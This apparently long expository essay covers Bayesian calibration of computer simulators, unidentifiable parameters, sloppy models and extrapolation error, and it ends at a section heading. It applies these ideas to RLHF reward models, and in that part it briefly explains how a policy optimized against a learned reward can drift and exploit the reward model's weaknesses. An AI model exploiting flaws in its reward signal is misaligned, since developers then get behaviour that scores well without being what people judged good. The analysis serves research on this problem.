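# Accurate Prediction Without Identified Parameters, and What Extrapolation and Optimization Change

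## Calibrated simulators and reward models: the background

Scientists and engineers use computer simulators to predict how a physical system will behave: how far a radioactive release will spread, say, or how large a weld will come out. A simulator needs conditions that people can set or measure in the real system, such as the height from which they drop a ball. It also needs parameters, numbers that nobody can set or measure directly. Statisticians call the estimation of these parameters from measurements of the real system calibration. (They use the same word for something unrelated, the matching of stated probabilities to observed frequencies.)

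In the usual statistical model of calibration, more measurements steadily improve predictions within the range of conditions measured, but widely different parameter values still fit equally well. This raises the question of whether it matters that a model's parameters are undetermined if the model predicts well.

The question also arises for reward models. A reward model is a statistical model, fitted to people's judgments of an AI system's answers, that scores new answers. Its data also don't determine all of its parameters. Besides using its predictions directly, developers train an AI system to produce answers that score highly, and this training can move the system toward answers unlike the ones people judged.

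### The Kennedy–O'Hagan equation

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed the model from which most later work on calibration starts. Modellers at the time typically fitted parameters by ad hoc adjustment and then predicted with the fitted values. Kennedy and O'Hagan wanted predictions that carried the remaining uncertainty about the parameters and that also corrected for faults in the simulator itself. They illustrated the method with data from a nuclear radiation release at Tomsk. Their equation is, in words,

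observation = simulator(x, θ) + discrepancy(x) + noise

and in symbols

z = f(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε.

Here x stands for the known conditions of a measurement and z for the measured result. The simulator f turns x and the parameters θ into a prediction. In simulations of implosions, for example, θ includes the yield stress of steel. All the measurements share a single θ, which Collins, Huerta and colleagues (2026) define as the "true or best-fitting" value in *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations*. The noise ε is the scatter between repeated measurements under the same conditions, and modelers usually assume it is normally distributed around zero. The original equation also multiplied the simulator by an unknown constant, but most later papers set that constant to 1, as Sung and Tuo note in *A review on computer model calibration*.

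The remaining term, δ(x), is the model discrepancy, the difference between reality and the simulator run at its true or best parameter values. It is needed because simulators simplify reality. Plumlee (2017), in *Bayesian calibration of inexact computer models*, gives the example of a ball falling through air and a simulator that ignores drag. The simulator computes the ball's height at time x as 8 + v₀x − gx²/2, where the initial velocity v₀ and the gravitational acceleration g are parameters. No choice of v₀ and g makes this curve match the real ball's path at every moment. A model is misspecified when, as here, no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. Without the δ term, calibration is ordinary curve fitting that treats the simulator as correct, and Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) show that the resulting estimates can be biased and overconfident.

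Adding δ creates a difficulty of its own, since δ is an unknown function and not a number. Kennedy and O'Hagan handled it in the Bayesian way. They started from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what one believes before seeing the data, and updated it on the measurements to get a posterior. For δ they used a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Its defining property is that the function's values at any finite list of conditions have a joint normal distribution. To specify one, a modeller supplies a mean, often zero (before the data come in, the simulator is as likely to be too high as too low), and a rule for how strongly the function's values at two conditions are correlated. A common rule makes the correlation

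exp(−γ(x − x′)²),

which is close to 1 when x and x′ are close together and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The constant γ sets how quickly it falls. Under this prior, the discrepancy for a ball dropped from 2 metres is almost the same as for one dropped from 2.1 metres, and may differ a great deal from the discrepancy at 4 metres. The prior thus commits the modeller to smoothness without committing to any formula for δ. Close to the measurements, the updated discrepancy follows the gaps between simulator and data. Far from them it drifts back to the prior mean, and the uncertainty around it grows.

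### Why the data cannot separate θ from the discrepancy

Write ζ(x) for what the real system does on average under conditions x. Take any parameter value θ at all, however absurd, and define

δ(x) = ζ(x) − f(x, θ).

Then f(x, θ) + δ(x) = ζ(x) for every x. Every θ therefore reproduces reality exactly when paired with its own δ, and measuring ζ cannot distinguish between these pairs. O'Hagan (2014) concludes in *Inverting an Imperfect Model* that an observer with unlimited data would learn ζ perfectly within the range of the measurements but would still not learn θ. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the kind being collected would determine it uniquely, so in this model ζ is identified within the range of the data and θ is not.

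The argument assumes that nothing restricts the shape of δ. In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, Li and Xiong (2026) repeat the argument with that condition, then add restrictions under which θ is identified. For instance, a modeller who knew that the simulator was exactly right under two or three particular conditions could rule out most pairs of θ and δ.

A Bayesian analysis will nevertheless return an estimate of θ, and often one that looks informative. Suppose that measurements have pinned down ζ completely. The posterior probability of a parameter value is then proportional to

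(prior probability of θ) × (prior probability of the discrepancy ζ − f(·, θ)).

Both factors come from the prior. The Gaussian process assigns a higher probability to a small, smooth discrepancy than to a large or jagged one, so the analysis ranks values of θ by the discrepancy they leave. This ranking depends on the modeller's assumptions about δ, and more measurements of the same kind don't change it, so the estimate is prior-dependent. Collins and colleagues write that the prior on the discrepancy can remain "a permanent fixture" of the result. Sung and Tuo describe a theorem for a simplified version of the method. It shows that as data accumulate, the most probable θ converges to the value that leaves the smallest discrepancy, with size defined by the prior's correlation rule. A different rule would generally lead to a different θ.

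Loeppky, Bingham and Welch (2006), in *Computer Model Calibration or Tuning in Practice*, illustrate this with a small chemical example. They generated artificial measurements of a substance whose concentration decays from 5 toward a residue of 1.5, with three readings at each of 11 times. In their simulator, the concentration decayed to zero at an unknown rate. They fixed that rate at various values between 0 and 3 and refitted the discrepancy for each. The simulator's curve and the discrepancy both changed considerably from one value to the next, but their sum hardly changed.

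Parameters can also be ambiguous even without discrepancy. If two parameters enter a simulator only through their product, doubling one and halving the other changes no prediction. Large simulators often have many such near-redundancies, a condition modellers call equifinality. Loeppky and colleagues observe that even a perfect match to the field data would not show that the parameter value producing it was the true one.

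### Physical parameters, tuning parameters and the aims of calibration

How much the ambiguity matters depends partly on the kind of parameter. A physical parameter has a meaning outside the simulator. Li and Xiong give examples from climate science, where researchers have used observations to infer the climate's sensitivity and the rate at which the deep ocean takes up heat. Modellers adjust a tuning parameter, which has no such meaning, only to bring the simulator's output closer to reality. It may be an artefact of the program, such as the spacing of the grid on which the computer solves its equations.

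A tuning parameter has no true value, so its "best" value depends on a criterion. One common choice is the θ that minimizes the squared difference between simulator and reality, summed over the whole range of conditions. Under mild assumptions, unlimited data determine this value, so it is identified. But Li and Xiong stress that when the simulator is imperfect, the best-fitting value of a physical parameter need not be the true one.

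Loeppky and colleagues note that the equation looks the same in both cases, and a parameter that is physical by definition can end up acting as a tuning parameter. The textbook chapter *Calibration and Sensitivity* gives a real example. Two statisticians dropped wiffle balls, which are light plastic balls full of holes, from 21 heights, three times each, and timed the falls. The simulator was the school formula t = √(2h/g), which leaves out air resistance, and the parameter to calibrate was g, the acceleration due to gravity. A simplified version of the Kennedy–O'Hagan method put g at 7.387 metres per second squared, about a quarter below the accepted 9.8. The low g compensates for the missing air resistance by lengthening the simulated fall. At middle heights it lengthens the fall too much, and the fitted discrepancy subtracts some of the added time. Kennedy and O'Hagan themselves warned,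 in a passage that Sung and Tuo quote, that it is dangerous to read calibrated values as the true physical ones.

O'Hagan distinguishes three aims of calibration. One is to learn the values of physical parameters, which requires splitting the sum f + δ correctly. Another is interpolation, or prediction within the range of conditions that the data cover. For example, the wiffle-ball data have a gap between drops from 2 metres and drops from 2.5 metres, and predicting a fall from 2.2 metres would be interpolation. Only the sum matters for interpolation. In *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, Tuo and Wu (2017) prove that a version of the model makes predictions of the physical response that converge on the truth, even though its parameter estimates may be unreasonable. A model has predictive adequacy if it predicts accurately enough for its purpose on cases like those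 in the data.

The remaining aim is extrapolation, or prediction outside the range of the data. An example is predicting the time of a fall from a tower with a model fitted to falls from a ladder. The user again needs only the sum, but at conditions where nobody has measured it. The measurements constrain the discrepancy δ only weakly there, so the prediction depends on the simulator at its calibrated θ and on the prior for δ.

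### Reward models

Developers of language models use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Proximal Preference Optimization* (2026) describes as the dominant way to align a model's outputs with human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Developers take a language model that has learned to predict text and train it further on good answers written by people. People then compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, which is much easier than writing an ideal answer. Developers fit a reward model to these choices, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

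One comparison in Liu and colleagues' survey concerns the question of who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person preferred that answer. To learn from such choices, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Let x be the prompt, y₁ and y₂ the two answers, and r(x, y) a number that measures how good answer y is. The model assumes that

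probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

If the two answers have equal rewards, the person is equally likely to choose either. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, the person has a 73 per cent chance of choosing it, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95 per cent. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that the formula can be derived by assuming that people perceive each answer's reward with a random error, which follows a particular bell-like distribution, and choose the answer whose reward seems higher. Unlike the Kennedy–O'Hagan equation, which has a separate term for the simulator's systematic error, the formula has no such term for systematic human error.

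Nobody observes r, so researchers fit a reward model by choosing the parameters that make people's observed choices most probable. The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. The score it gives after fitting is the learned reward, which is meant to estimate the true reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explicitly distinguishes the two.

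Comparisons give information only about differences in reward, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Liu and colleagues show that comparisons can leave more than this constant undetermined. If the reward is a weighted sum of the answer's features, η₁φ₁ + η₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is a feature and each η is its weight, then each comparison depends on the weights only through the differences between the two answers' features. When the two answers in every pair have the same value of some feature, its weight drops out of the calculation, and any value of the weight fits the data equally well.

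The last stage uses the learned reward as a target. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the language model is a policy, a rule for choosing responses, and π(y | x) is the probability that it answers prompt x with y. Developers look for the policy that maximizes

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average runs over prompts and over the policy's own answers to them. The reference policy π_ref is normally the language model as it stood before this stage. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another: the average, over answers drawn from π, of the logarithm of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). It is zero if the policy has not changed. A policy that rules out half of the reference policy's answers, by probability, and keeps the rest in proportion has a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69. The constant β sets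 the price of moving away. Developers include the penalty, Liu and colleagues write, because a policy trained on the reward alone may drift far from where it started and exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

The best policy for this objective has an exact formula, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses to analyse the method:

π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β).

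If training reached this optimum, it would multiply the odds between two answers by the exponential of their reward difference divided by β. For a difference of 1, that factor is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1, so under a weak penalty small errors in the learned reward can produce large changes in behaviour. (Direct preference optimization, a popular variant, rearranges this formula to express the reward through the policy, which allows it to fit the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model.) Adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt does not change the policy, but an undetermined weight on a feature can change it once the policy can produce answers that differ in that feature.

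## The case for accepting unidentified parameters when predictions are accurate

Most people who calibrate a simulator want to predict something, such as how large the next weld will be or how long the next ball will take to fall. Many of them know that their data don't determine θ but use the simulator anyway. They have good reasons, some mathematical and some from experience with models whose parameters nobody could identify.

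### Prediction within the range of the data

Interpolation needs only the sum of the model output f(x, θ) and the discrepancy δ(x). Refitting the discrepancy compensates for a poor choice of θ at the measured points, but may not do so exactly between them. Tuo and Wu worked out how large the remaining error can be.

Their simplest theorem assumes measurements without noise. Fix any θ, subtract the simulator's output from the measurements, interpolate what is left with the Gaussian process, and add the simulator back. The error of the resulting prediction, at any point of the region studied, is at most

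C × h^ν × (size of the function ζ − f(·, θ)).

Here h is the largest distance from any point of the region to the nearest measurement, and ν describes how smooth the Gaussian process is. The "size" of a function reflects its roughness as well as its height, and the constant C does not depend on θ. As measurements fill the region, h and the error both go to zero for every θ. Given drops from enough heights, someone who fixed g at 5 in the wiffle-ball simulator and someone who fixed it at 12 would converge on the same correct predictions for the heights in between.

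The result is similar with noisy measurements. If n measurements fall at random over the region and there are d conditions, the typical error shrinks in proportion to n raised to the power −(ν + d/2)/(2ν + 2d). With one condition and ν = 1, the power is −3/8, so a hundred times as many measurements cut the error to a little under a fifth of its original size. No method can achieve a faster rate for functions of that smoothness. The worst error anywhere in the region also goes to zero, though more slowly. The method's reported uncertainty converges on the scatter of the measurements, which is the lowest uncertainty any predictor can achieve.

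The theorems require a bounded region that the measurements fill. The simulator must always give the same output for the same inputs and be fast enough to run within the statistical analysis. The prior must come from the Matérn family, a standard set of correlation rules with a smoothness setting that the modeller must fix in advance. The gap between simulator and reality must be at least as smooth as that setting implies, which rules out a system that jumps, such as a metal that melts partway through the range. Tuo and Wu believe that predictions would still converge under other correlation rules, but did not prove it.

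Parameter estimates still depend on the prior and have no such guarantee. This is why Collins and colleagues can say in one sentence that the method is still widely considered a "gold standard for interpolative prediction" and that it has serious drawbacks for learning parameters. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (Smyl, 2025) lists focusing on prediction instead of strict identification among the established responses to the confounding of θ and δ.

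Tuo and Wu acknowledge that calibration does not improve the rate at which predictions converge. A Gaussian process fitted to the measurements without a simulator would converge equally fast. A well-chosen θ shrinks the gap that the Gaussian process has to learn, which lowers the bound by a constant factor. When ν = 1, for example, halving the size of the gap helps as much as halving the distance between measurements. This can help a great deal when each measurement is expensive. But the guarantee does not depend on the physics in the simulator, and it is most reliable when data are so plentiful that the simulator is almost unnecessary.

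### Sloppy models in systems biology

Systems biologists simulate networks of reacting molecules in cells using differential equations with dozens of unknown reaction rates. These models usually have no discrepancy term, but their parameters are still ambiguous because the outputs depend strongly on a few combinations of parameters and barely at all on the rest. Biologists call such models "sloppy".

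A two-parameter model shows the idea. Suppose that a drug leaves the blood through the liver at rate a and through the kidneys at rate b. The fraction still in the blood after t hours is

e^(−(a + b)t).

Blood samples can determine a + b, say 0.5 per hour, but not a and b separately. For example, a = 0.1, b = 0.4 gives exactly the same curve as a = 0.4, b = 0.1. On a plot of a against b, the pairs that fit form a line. Moving along this line doesn't change the curve, but moving across it quickly worsens the fit, so modellers call that direction stiff.

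In a typical sloppy model the fit does get worse along the line, only very slowly. The misfit might grow as

(change in a + b)² + 0.000001 × (change in a − b)².

A change in a − b must then be a thousand times as large as a change in a + b to worsen the fit by the same amount. The coefficients 1 and 0.000001 are, up to a common factor, the eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives of the misfit. Researchers judge sloppiness by how widely these eigenvalues are spread.

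*Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (Gutenkunst, Casey and colleagues, 2007) reports spreads of more than a million in three biological models. One describes how growth factors send signals inside a line of rat tumour cells, and has 48 parameters fitted to fewer than 70 data points. The paper also reports sloppiness in a calculation from quantum physics and in the fitting of sums of exponentials, but fitting a plane to a set of points is not sloppy.

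The ambiguity does not trouble them. They write that biologists care about a network's structure, meaning its components and how these interact, and that the parameter values are generally of little interest. They also argue that fitting all the parameters together usually constrains predictions better than measuring each one separately. In the drug example, measuring a and b separately, each with an independent error of 0.1, would leave their sum uncertain by about 0.14. A fit to blood samples might leave a and b each anywhere between 0 and 0.5 but still fix their sum to within 0.01, because an error in one compensates for the error in the other.

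Accepting unidentified parameters still requires a modeller to consider more than one good fit. Gutenkunst and colleagues draw a large sample of parameter sets, each with a probability that falls exponentially with its misfit, compute the prediction from every set, and report the spread. Where the spread is narrow, an experiment can contradict the model. For one protein in the growth-factor model, a reading of three-quarters of full activity after eight minutes would have fallen outside the spread and suggested a fault in the network's structure. An approximation that treats the model as linear near its best fit needs less computation, but it gave a spread so wide that the same reading would not have suggested a fault.

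White, Tolman and colleagues (2016), in *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems*, looked at what happens when modellers try to remove the ambiguity. They started from the same growth-factor model, which had correctly predicted the results of new experiments even though its original data left individual parameters uncertain by factors of 50 to a million. Another group had since searched some 164,000 possible experiments and chosen five that together should fix every parameter to within 10 per cent.

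That forecast was based on the assumption that the 48-parameter model was true. White and colleagues dropped this assumption and used a more detailed model, with 70 parameters, in place of real cells. The detailed model replaced a common shortcut formula for enzyme reactions with the two-step reactions that the formula approximates. They chose its parameters so that the shortcut should be off by no more than 10 per cent in any reaction. They then simulated the five experiments with the detailed model, added noise, and fitted the 48-parameter model to the results.

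The fit was very poor. With 7,000 data points, noise alone should have produced a misfit of about 7,000, but the best fits never got below 96,000. White and colleagues summarize this as a model error 3.7 times the measurement noise. The parameters were now known to within about 40 per cent, compared with a factor of a million before. But the effective error on each predicted protein activity had also grown, from 10 per cent to about 40, and a range of 40 per cent on either side of a prediction covers nearly every possible outcome.

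They saw the same thing with real measurements. A six-parameter model of DNA repair described how many mouse intestinal cells survive two doses of radiation. Fitted to 19 experiments, it reproduced the observation that survival depends on whether the larger dose comes first, and its ratio of error to noise was 0.76. The researchers then searched 21,870 conditions for those that would best determine the parameters, ran the chosen ones with some repeats, and fitted the model to all 35 experiments. The ratio rose to 2.0, and the model no longer predicted the effect of dose order.

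Their explanation is that every model omits some mechanisms. Under the original conditions, the omitted mechanisms, like most of the included parameters, hardly affect the output. Experiments chosen to make every included parameter matter are likely to make the omitted mechanisms matter too, and the model cannot represent them.

I would be wrong to conclude from this that knowing parameters does harm.

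The new experimental conditions caused the damage by exposing errors in the model that the old ones had hidden. The growth-factor case is also a simulation, and the researchers inferred the loss of predictive power from the size of the misfit. Two cases cannot show how common the problem is, but they do count against the assumption that better parameter estimates always bring better predictions. White and colleagues advise modellers to look for informative experiments only where the model is accurate. As an alternative, they mention choosing experiments whose results depend on the same few parameter combinations as the desired prediction.

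### Marschak's principle

The economist Jacob Marschak stated the general idea decades earlier, in *Economic Measurements for Policy and Prediction* (1953). He held that knowledge is useful if it helps someone make the best decision. What an investigator has to estimate therefore depends on the decision, which may require only certain combinations of a model's parameters, or none of them individually.

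Marschak's example is a monopolist whose product the government taxes. In a simple version, the firm can sell q units at a price of m − q, each unit costs c to make, and the tax is t per unit. Its profit is then

(m − c − t)q − q².

While the tax stays the same, the firm can choose its output from a curve fitted to past outputs and profits, with no theory of demand or cost. If the tax is about to change, the old curve will be wrong, and the firm needs to know how the tax enters the profit calculation to correct it. Even then, it doesn't need to know m and c separately. For example, without a tax, a firm with m = 20 and c = 4 and a firm with m = 30 and c = 14 both have the profit curve 16q − q² and do best by making 8 units. A tax of 4 per unit changes both curves to 12q − q², and the best output falls to 6 for both.

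If the government instead takes 25 per cent of the price, the best output is about 7.3 units for one firm and 5.7 for the other, although their records of output and profit before the tax were identical. The outputs differ because the effect of this tax depends on parameters that made no difference to the effect of the earlier policy.

The government's own problem, choosing the tax rate, has the same character. If the rate has varied in the past, officials can fit tax revenue to the rate directly. If it has never varied, they have to work out how the firm would respond, and for that they need to know something about its demand and costs. (Robert Lucas's later critique of economic policy evaluation concerns responses of this kind.)

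Marschak's principle therefore supports people who accept unidentified parameters. But to apply it, they have to say in advance which decision the model will serve and how that decision enters the model, and a good fit to past data doesn't provide either.

### Sloppy parameters that can be identified

Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto (2014) show in *Sloppy models can be identifiable* that a sloppy model's parameters can still be estimated, though some modellers have taken sloppiness as proof that they can't. A parameter is structurally identifiable if perfect measurements, continuous and free of noise, would determine its value. It is practically identifiable if the real, noisy measurements determine it with acceptable confidence. Sloppiness instead concerns only the ratio between the uncertainties of the best-determined and worst-determined combinations of parameters. If the data fix one combination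 to within 0.001 per cent and another to within 1 per cent, the model is sloppy even though both combinations are well known. Halving every error bar would make both estimates more precise but leave the ratio unchanged.

Chis and colleagues found that all six sloppy models they examined, including the 48-parameter growth-factor model, were structurally identifiable, at least locally, meaning that no nearby parameter values would give the same output. In a simulated chain of 14 reactions, well-designed experiments reduced the average confidence interval to 4.7 per cent of the parameter's value and the widest to 10.5 per cent, though the model was still sloppy. In a simulated network of six genes, they compared a set of experiments chosen to minimize sloppiness with a set chosen to improve the worst-determined combination of parameters. The second set left the model more than twenty times as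 sloppy by their measure but gave narrower confidence intervals, averaging 16.9 per cent against 22.8 per cent.

They also show that a model's predictions depend on its sloppy parameters, contrary to a common misreading. In a model of ethanol production, changing one poorly determined parameter altered the predicted output late in the run unless a second parameter changed to compensate. Similarly, in the drug example, raising a from 0.1 to 0.4 leaves the blood curve unchanged only if b falls by 0.3.

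These results assume that the model accurately describes the system apart from its unknown parameters. White and colleagues accept the distinction between sloppy and unidentifiable parameters and studied what happens when that assumption fails, so the two sets of findings are compatible. Together they suggest that a modeller should find out why a parameter is uncertain before accepting the uncertainty. More or better data can often make the estimate of a sloppy parameter precise, but no amount of data of the same kind will identify θ in the Kennedy–O'Hagan model with an unrestricted discrepancy. The successes of sloppy models therefore show that predictions can be accurate despite great uncertainty about parameters, but they are not evidence about the Kennedy–O'Hagan ambiguity.

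### Prediction without causal understanding

Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Simulating is not always understanding*. They agree that sloppiness helps models forecast reliably, but argue that it obstructs causal understanding for the same reason. If a model's output hardly depends on most of its parameters, a match between the output and the data reveals little about those parameters, or about whether the mechanism they describe operates in the cell.

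Researchers compared two models of cell division in early frog embryos, where cells divide on a regular cycle. The detailed model has 13 free parameters. The minimal one has three, because it replaces part of the reaction network with a response curve that experimenters have measured directly. Both can reproduce a cycle of about 40 minutes. The researchers then scanned pairs of values for the rates at which the cell makes and destroys a key protein. In the detailed model, about 85 per cent of the pairs could produce a cycle within a minute of 40, given a suitable choice of the other 11 parameters. In the minimal model, only about 2 per cent could. Measuring the cycle's length therefore barely constrains the two rates in the detailed model, but narrows them considerably in the minimal one.

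An obvious objection is that the minimal model used an extra measurement, the response curve. Gelens and colleagues concede this but argue that the detailed model would benefit less from it. In the detailed model, the curve depends on all 11 internal parameters together, so fitting it would only produce another large set of equally good parameter values. Their argument is plausible, but they did not test it by scanning the detailed model again with the curve imposed.

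Their dispute with Gutenkunst and colleagues is narrower than it looks, because both groups care more about the structure of the network than about individual rates. When predictions are narrow, they can fail, and a failure is evidence against the structure. A success is weaker evidence for it, since many other structures might have predicted the same thing. Gelens and colleagues adopt the philosopher Wendy Parker's view that a model should be judged by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose, so a model may be adequate for forecasting but not for explaining.

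Causal understanding is also practical, because it includes knowing what would happen if someone changed a component. Suppose the patient's kidneys fail, so that b drops to zero. Every blood sample taken while the kidneys worked fits both a = 0.1 and a = 0.4, but after four hours without kidney function, two-thirds of the drug would still be in the blood if a is 0.1 and only a fifth if a is 0.4.

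### When acceptance is sound

The new cases must come from conditions the data cover. Tuo and Wu's guarantee holds only inside the region the measurements fill, and the models White and colleagues studied lost their predictive power when the experiments moved to other conditions. The data must also cover the combination of conditions, not just the range of each one. If an engineer has measured short welds at high current and long welds at low current, a long weld at high current is outside the data, even though neither its length nor its current is new.

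The quantity predicted also has to be the one measured, or one that depends on the parameters in the same way. Blood samples allow accurate predictions of the drug's future level in the same patient's blood, but not of how much of the drug will pass into the urine, even if the dose is unchanged. That share is 80 per cent if b is 0.4 and 20 per cent if b is 0.1.

Finally, acting on the model must not change the conditions under which its predictions held. Forecasting tomorrow's rain does not affect the weather, but introducing a new kind of tax changes the relation between output and profit that officials used to predict the tax's effects. A search for the best option can be safe if it stays within a region where prediction errors are bounded. If no prediction in the region is wrong by more than e, the option with the highest predicted value there falls short of the true best in the region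 by at most 2e, and Tuo and Wu's results imply that e shrinks as data accumulate. This guarantee does not cover a search that can leave the region, because such a search follows the highest predicted value even where no one has taken measurements. Training a policy against a reward model is a search of this kind unless something keeps the policy close to the answers that people judged.

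## The case that extrapolation needs more than a good fit

Engineers often build a simulator because they can't take the measurements they need. They may calibrate models of separate components and combine them to predict how the whole system will behave, or calibrate a model under laboratory conditions and use it for conditions that no laboratory can produce. Woody, Ghaffari and Hund (2019), in *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors*, note that nobody can check such predictions directly. Most of the evidence for the simulator is then its accuracy within the range of the data, and there are good reasons to think this evidence is weak.

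Extrapolation can fail even when the simulator is exactly right, as in the drug example when the patient's kidneys stop working. In *Think before you fit*, Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) warn that parameters that are unidentifiable and unimportant in one setting can become critical in another. They accept uncertainty about such parameters only if the intended predictions can be shown not to depend on them.

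Most simulators are also wrong in some respect, and this causes a further problem.

### The simple machine

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan studied this problem in *Learning about physical parameters* (2014), using an imaginary machine that turns effort x into work. Their simulator assumes that work is proportional to effort:

work = βx.

The true value of β is 0.65. The real machine also suffers friction, which wastes a larger share of the effort the harder the machine runs, so its actual output is

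0.65x / (1 + x/20).

β has a physical meaning even though the simulator is wrong. It is the slope of the real curve at x = 0, which is the machine's efficiency when the load is too small for friction to matter.

Suppose that a modeller ignores the discrepancy and fits the straight line to measurements by least squares. The real machine produces 0.59 units of work per unit of effort at x = 2, 0.54 at x = 4 and 0.50 at x = 6. The fitted β is a weighted average of these ratios over the range of the data, with weights proportional to x². Every ratio is below 0.65, so unlimited data from any range give too low a value, and different ranges give different values. O'Hagan reports these estimates, with standard deviations after the ± sign:

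| Number of measurements | x from 0.1 to 2 | x from 0.1 to 4 | x from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 ± 0.063 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.533 ± 0.023 |
| 31 | 0.656 ± 0.038 | 0.570 ± 0.017 | 0.529 ± 0.011 |
| 91 | 0.611 ± 0.021 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.528 ± 0.007 |
| Unlimited | 0.605 | 0.565 | 0.529 |

The estimate of 0.656 is close to the true value only because of noise in that sample. In the middle column, the estimate is three standard deviations from the true value with 11 measurements and more than six with 91, so more data make the modeller more confident in a wrong value.

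The errors carry over to predictions. With β at 0.565, the simulator predicts 0.85 units of work at x = 1.5, where the real machine produces 0.91. At x = 6, outside the range from 0.1 to 4, it predicts 3.39, but the real output is 3.00.

O'Hagan remarks that even in this simple case, it takes a lot of data to see from the fit that the real curve bends. Calibrating separately on parts of the data is a more sensitive check, which Woody and colleagues recommend as a diagnostic. If the simulator were right, calibrating on low and high values of x would give the same β apart from noise. Here the estimates are 0.605 and 0.529, which shows that something is missing from the simulator. The check can't reveal a fault that first appears beyond the range of the data.

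### The hot-and-cold example

O'Hagan's other example has two parameters and a more practical question. Someone puts an object into a hot medium that is itself cooling, so the object warms up and then cools down. How hot will it get? The simulator gives its temperature at time t as

θ₁t × exp(−θ₂t),

where θ₁ is the initial heating rate and θ₂ controls the cooling. According to this formula, the temperature peaks at time 1/θ₂ and reaches θ₁/(eθ₂), where e is about 2.718. The real temperature follows a different curve,

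10t / (1 + t²/10)^1.5,

on which the initial heating rate is 10 and the peak is 12.17. O'Hagan took 91 measurements from each of three periods and again fitted the simulator without a discrepancy term.

| Period measured | Initial heating rate | Time of peak | Peak temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 10.57 | 5.00 | 19.42 |
| 0.2 to 2 | 11.11 | 3.61 | 14.75 |
| 0.4 to 4 | 12.77 | 2.52 | 11.85 |
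| Truth | 10 | 2.24 | 12.17 |

The first two periods end before the real peak, so estimating the peak requires extrapolation. The estimate from the shortest period is about 60 per cent too high. Its error is more than 7, although the reported standard deviation is 1.55. The longest period includes the peak, and the estimate from it is much better, though still four standard deviations from the true value.

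The estimates of the heating rate show the opposite pattern. They are 6 per cent too high with the shortest period and 28 per cent too high with the longest, because the simulator can fit the rest of the curve only by fitting the start badly. A modeller who chose the data that best predicted the peak would therefore get the worst estimate of this physical parameter.

### Adding a discrepancy term

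Kennedy and O'Hagan's discrepancy term partly fixes this problem. When Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan added one to the simple machine, with a Gaussian process prior centred on zero, predictions at x = 1.5 were correct and improved with more data. The estimate of β became much less certain, which is better than false confidence, but it still missed the true value. Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, quote average estimates of 0.535 from 31 measurements and 0.533 from 61.

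The reason is that the prior assigns more probability to small discrepancies. If β is 0.65, the discrepancy is

−0.65x² / (20 + x),

which is negative at every positive x and reaches −0.43 at x = 4. If β is 0.533, the gap between simulator and reality never exceeds 0.12 between 0 and 4. The analysis therefore favours the wrong β, however many measurements it has from the same range.

At x = 6, more data did not improve the prediction either. This follows from how a Gaussian process extrapolates. For any given β, the updated estimate of the discrepancy at a new point x is

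w₁ρ(x, x₁) + w₂ρ(x, x₂) + … + wₙρ(x, xₙ),

where x₁ to xₙ are the measured points and ρ is the prior correlation between the discrepancy's values at two points. The weights w depend on the measured gaps but not on x. With the common correlation rule exp(−γ(x − x′)²) and γ = 1, the correlation with a measurement at x = 4 is 0.78 at x = 4.5, 0.02 at x = 6 and 0.0001 at x = 7. As x moves away from the data, every term in the sum shrinks to zero.

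Far from the data, only the prior for the discrepancy remains. Tuo and Wu say this prior usually has mean zero and the same variance everywhere. The best prediction there is the calibrated simulator's output with no correction, and the uncertainty about the discrepancy is whatever the modeller assumed before seeing any data. A smaller γ would extend the correction further, but the correction would still eventually fade.

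For the simple machine, the uncorrected simulator with β at 0.533 predicts 3.2 at x = 6, fairly close to the real 3.0. O'Hagan calls this prediction acceptable but says that predictions get worse for larger x. Woody and colleagues repeated the calibration with 60 measurements and got a 95 per cent interval for β of 0.48 to 0.58. At x = 10, this range gives simulator outputs between 4.8 and 5.8, while the real output is 4.3. The prior on the discrepancy widens the prediction interval by at most a fixed amount, but the error grows without limit as x increases, because the simulator's output keeps rising and the real machine can never produce more than 13 units of work.

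Because extrapolation relies on the simulator alone, it matters how well the simulator fits without its correction. Gu and Wang (2017), in *An improved approach to Bayesian computer model calibration and prediction*, observe that a simulator calibrated alongside a Gaussian process sometimes fits the data poorly on its own. At x = 2, for example, the real machine produces 1.18 units, while the best-fitting line gives 1.13 and the line with β at 0.533 gives 1.07. Gu and Wang modify the prior to make a large total discrepancy less probable, which draws the simulator closer to the data. This avoids an unnecessarily bad simulator, but it can't add the physics that the simulator lacks.

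### Putting knowledge of the discrepancy into the prior

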